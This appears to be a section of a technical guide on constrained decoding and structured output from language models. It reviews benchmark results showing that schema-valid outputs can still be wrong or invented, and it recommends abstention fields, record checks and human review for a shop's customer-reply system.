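Many useful rules compare the text with data that a program can store. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) checks the SQL that models write from English questions against the names of a database's tables and columns. When asked for people's cell phone numbers, one model selected a column called `cell_phone`, but the real column was `cell_number`, so the checker rejects the invented name. For another question, the model wrote `select maker, model from car_makers`. The checker rejects this query because, although both columns exist in the database, only the table `model_list` contains both.

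*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) uses more data in its checks. For charts, its checker reads the user's table and allows only field names that occur in it, with types that fit the values. For database queries, it allows only numbers that are very common or that appear in the user's question. This rule can require that the year in a query also appear in the question, but it can't check whether the user meant before or after that year.

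In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) enforced the type rules of the programming language TypeScript, which determine where a program may use a number, a text or another kind of value. Suppose a program contains `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. A grammar would allow a closing bracket here. The type checker blocks it, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and finds `.toString()`, which it allows the model to write. To keep the search finite, the type checker ignores very complicated types, which makes the mask sound but not complete.

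The table shows the percentage of outputs that were valid and the percentage that were right. "Valid" means that a query or chart ran, or that a program compiled.

| Task and model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Right, unconstrained | Right, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, T5-3B (PICARD) | 88 | 98 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| Database queries, Codex (Synchromesh) | 73 | 85 | 56 | 61 |
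| Charts, Codex (Synchromesh) | 87 | 99 | 39 | 40 |
| Calendar commands, Codex (Synchromesh) | 79 | 97 | 45 | 46 |
| TypeScript programs, Gemma 2 27B | 97.6 | 99.7 | 69.5 | 71.2 |

Validity rose more than accuracy in every row. A constraint can fix an output that gets a detail wrong, but not one whose overall approach is wrong. In an example from Poesia and colleagues, a user asked for a separate scatter plot for each origin in a table of cars. GPT-3 used the chart type "scatterplot", which the chart language doesn't have. With the constraint, it used the valid type "point", but it drew a single chart with the points coloured by origin. A chart counted as correct only if its description matched the reference exactly.

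Choosing better examples for the prompt raised Codex's accuracy on the calendar commands from 45 to 63 percent. When Poesia and colleagues then added the constraint, the share of valid commands rose from 90 to 99 percent, but accuracy stayed at 63 percent.

A query that returns the right result can still be wrong. Scholak and colleagues counted 79.3 percent of their queries as right when they ran each one on a single set of data, but only 71.9 percent when they ran each one on several versions of its database. The remaining 7.4 percent had matched the expected result by luck. The shop should likewise test generated queries on more than one set of records.

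Type rules can prevent many more compilation errors than grammar rules. Only about 6 percent of the compilation errors in the TypeScript tests were syntax errors, while enforcing types removed 75 percent of compilation errors on one set of programming tasks and 56 percent on another. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, with an average relative increase of 3.5 percent. For Gemma 2 27B, the constraint made 26 more programs compile, of which 17 passed the tests and 9 gave wrong results.

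In one task, the model had to write a function that finds a number's largest divisor smaller than itself. The model's loop could end without returning anything, which the type rules forbid, so the constraint made the model add another statement. It added `return 1`, and the program compiled. If the loop had started at `n` instead of `n - 1`, the function would have returned every positive number unchanged and still passed the type check. Tests can catch such a mistake in a finished program, but a mask generally can't prevent it during generation, because no program can decide for every prefix whether it can still become code that computes the right result.

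The type constraint could also keep a model from finishing a program, which caused most of the remaining compilation errors. For example, when the checker blocked CodeLlama from using `.sort` on a number, the model used `.toString` instead and kept extending the same expression until it reached the length limit. A single expression that grows very long is a sign of this problem.

### Orders that fit the schema and are still wrong

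In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured the gap between form and meaning with OrderBench, a set of 300 invented restaurant orders. The model reads a customer's message and returns a JSON document with a status, the items ordered, and any allergies or dietary needs. It must accept the order, ask a question, or reject it as unsafe. Because the menu has only seven items, a program can compare every answer with the one correct result.

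Four open models received the schema in the prompt, and the provider enforced it in half of the runs. "Fully right" means the status, items and dietary needs were all exactly correct. "Unsafe" means the model accepted an order it shouldn't have, because of an allergy or dietary conflict or an unavailable item or extra. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Fits schema: prompt only | Fits schema: enforced | Fully right: prompt only | Fully right: enforced | Unsafe: prompt only | Unsafe: enforced |
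|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 100 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 100 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 100 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7 | 100 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 45.0 | 41.7 |

Enforcing the schema made every document fit it, but only 2 percent of Gemma's documents were fully correct. Enforcement also reduced unsafe acceptances for Llama and Gemma, but the changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

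The scoring counts even an omitted default size as an error, so "fully right" may make the models look worse than a restaurant would find them. GPT-OSS was fully right on only 11 of the 30 orders with a dietary conflict. But it chose the wrong status in only 4 of all 300 cases, so in at least 15 of its 19 failures on dietary conflicts, it chose the right status but recorded the details wrongly.

OrderBench is the work of a single author, with synthetic messages, one prompt and one provider. Three of the models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and all four are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a current model would fail. The examples are more useful, because they show which kinds of error the shop can prevent by changing its software. Li lists five, all of which fitted the schema:

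| Customer's message | What the model did | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Classic burger with pineapple." | Added pineapple to the burger | A schema that lists the extras for each item |
| "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." | Accepted the order | A rule comparing allergies with ingredients |
| "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." | Accepted the order | The same rule |
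| "I need a vegan option, classic burger with extra cheese." | Accepted the order | A rule comparing dietary needs with the menu |
| "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." | Ordered two bowls with avocado | Understanding the message |

A tighter schema prevents the model from listing pineapple as an extra, but it doesn't make the model ask the customer about it. The model may order a plain burger or choose a different extra from the list. Software that compares the order with the customer's message could detect that "pineapple" is missing and ask the customer about it.

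The peanut rule needs the menu's allergen data and a record of the allergy. If the model writes the allergy before the items, a mask could exclude satay noodles from then on, though an ordinary program that checks the finished order is easier to write. Both methods compare the menu with what the model recorded, so they allow the noodles if the model doesn't record the allergy. A restaurant could catch this by searching the original message for words such as "peanut" and having staff read any order where such a word appears in the message but not in the record.

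Menu data can't prevent the mistake with the two bowls. Another customer might want avocado in both, so the system has to allow either order. A model that understands the message better will make this mistake less often, and reading the order back gives the customer a chance to correct it.

### Wrong values in valid documents

Models make the same kind of error when copying facts from a document, which is a simpler task than taking an order. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a reference. On 5,000 records based on ordinary text, the median model's output fitted the schema 97.5 percent of the time, but the best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0 percent of the values right. GPT-5.4 fitted the schema nearly every time and got 82.5 percent of the values right, but only 48.6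 percent of its answers had no errors.

Scores were lower for text extracted from page images, where the best model got 67.2 percent of values right, and for meeting transcripts, where the best got 23.7 percent. In one meeting, participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". The value has the right type and sounds plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript reveals the error.

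Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An answer of "United States" is marked wrong if the reference is "American", and so is a list with the right entries in a different order. About 3 percent of the text records may also have contained errors before correction. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, sells a related product, and its own model, Interfaze-Beta, came fifth on text.

In the main test, the schema was only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meeting transcripts with the providers enforcing the schema. With enforcement, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of GPT-5.4's outputs that fitted the schema fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent. As in the earlier engine tests, cut-off replies or partial enforcement may explain the drop.

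### Leaving room for "not known"

A schema that doesn't allow a refusal usually doesn't allow "not known" either, so the model may have to invent a value. Suppose a field for the customer's mood permits only `positive` and `negative`, and the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to saying that it can't tell, 0.06 to `positive` and 0.04 to `negative`. After masking, `positive` has a probability of 0.60, and nothing in the output shows that the chosen value was a guess.

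*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with social media posts. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, and the model had to describe how people had reacted without seeing the text of any reply. The table shows how often, in percent, six of the 13 models invented a reaction. In the middle column, the format allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field.

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON with a way to abstain | JSON without one |
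|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the format matters, because it almost never invented a reaction in ordinary text but always did when the fields were compulsory. The format made little difference for most of the open models, which usually invented a reaction in ordinary text too. In the last column, Haiku's figure is zero and Opus's is low because both models often broke the format to explain that they couldn't answer. They could do this because the format was only requested in these runs, whereas a mask would have enforced it.

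Usman also ran five open models under a real mask that included the option to abstain. In 40 attempts each, none used it in any of the three fields that described the reaction. So the option to abstain is necessary, but some models don't use it. The feasible mass may not reveal the problem. GPT-5.5 filled in the fields without any mask, so given the schema, it already assigned most of the probability to an invented answer.

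The type of field affects whether the model can report that information is missing. In a second test, on support tickets for calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 cases because that field offered only a fixed list. In the quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote in all 20 cases that no quotation was available. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly. *PhantomFill* is a single author's work on synthetic examples, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the formats.

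Multiple-choice tests show the same problem on a larger scale. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was valid, warning that a wrong choice would lose a point. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9 to 52.2 percent of cases. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a range of 12.0 to 97.5 percent for eleven models in a similar test. Removing the fixed options can help. In *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o declined to answer 57.1 percent of one group of unanswerable questions about images when it had options, and 89.2 percent when it didn't.

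The wording of the instruction mattered more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt described only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2 percent of the questions it had reliably solved before Kim and Jung removed the right answer. When the prompt also said to abstain if no option was valid, the figure fell to 9.1 percent. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points had little effect.

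An option to abstain can also reduce the number of correct answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points across three models, which chose "Unknown" 34.5 percent of the time. The same option had little effect on questions with four choices. When the researchers removed "Unknown", the models correctly answered about 66 percent of the questions on which they had abstained. If the models guessed at random whenever they could not work out an answer, they worked out about a third of these answers and guessed the rest, so many of the abstentions were reasonable.

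### Checking a reply before using it

The shop can add the value `not_known` to the `status` field it already uses for refusals, and say in the prompt when to use it. The field should come after any working and before the values that depend on it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a similar format, with a `decision` field containing "answer" or "abstain" before the answer itself. As the paper's title indicates, this format doesn't protect against a misleading source. Before relying on the field, the shop should test it on messages with and without an answer, and count both invented answers and needless abstentions.

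The next step is to compare the product, the refund and the date with the shop's records. Free text needs more care, because the `message` field may contain "Friday" while the `delivery_date` field contains a Thursday. It is safer for the model to write placeholders for such facts, as in "Your parcel should arrive on [date]", and for the software to insert the recorded values. A pattern that forbids digits in `message` blocks most other dates but would still allow "tomorrow".

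Some claims rest on a written source, such as the returns policy or an earlier email, instead of a database record. For these, the schema can require a quotation from the source next to each claim. A program can then check that the quotation appears there word for word, which would catch every invented quotation from a call that nobody transcribed. The check doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, and the model's own account of its evidence isn't reliable enough to settle this. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,182 questions about products from shopping livestreams and had them report whether the evidence was complete, partly missing, insufficient or contradictory. The most accurate model chose the right answer 86.83 percent of the time but described the evidence correctly in only 38.50 percent of cases.

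A person or a second model has to make that comparison, and both can be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a false claim, and the second check catches 80 percent of these but also stops 4 percent of the correct replies. It holds back 40 false replies and 38 correct ones. Of the 922 that customers receive, 10 are still false. The check reduces the share of false replies from 5 percent to about 1 percent, but staff have to look at the 78 replies it holds back.

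If any check fails, the software should stop before it sends the reply or pays the refund, and ask the customer or pass the case to staff. Li recommends this for orders and warns against automatic repair where safety is involved. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a similar gate, which blocks an answer if the model declines or if a separate score crosses a threshold.

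Automatic retries are riskier here than for faulty JSON. If the software reports a conflict between satay noodles and a peanut allergy, the model can resolve it by deleting the allergy. A retry should therefore never change what the customer said about their own needs. Li also suggests storing each output with its check results. The shop can rerun these cases whenever it changes the model, prompt or schema to see whether an error it had fixed has returned.
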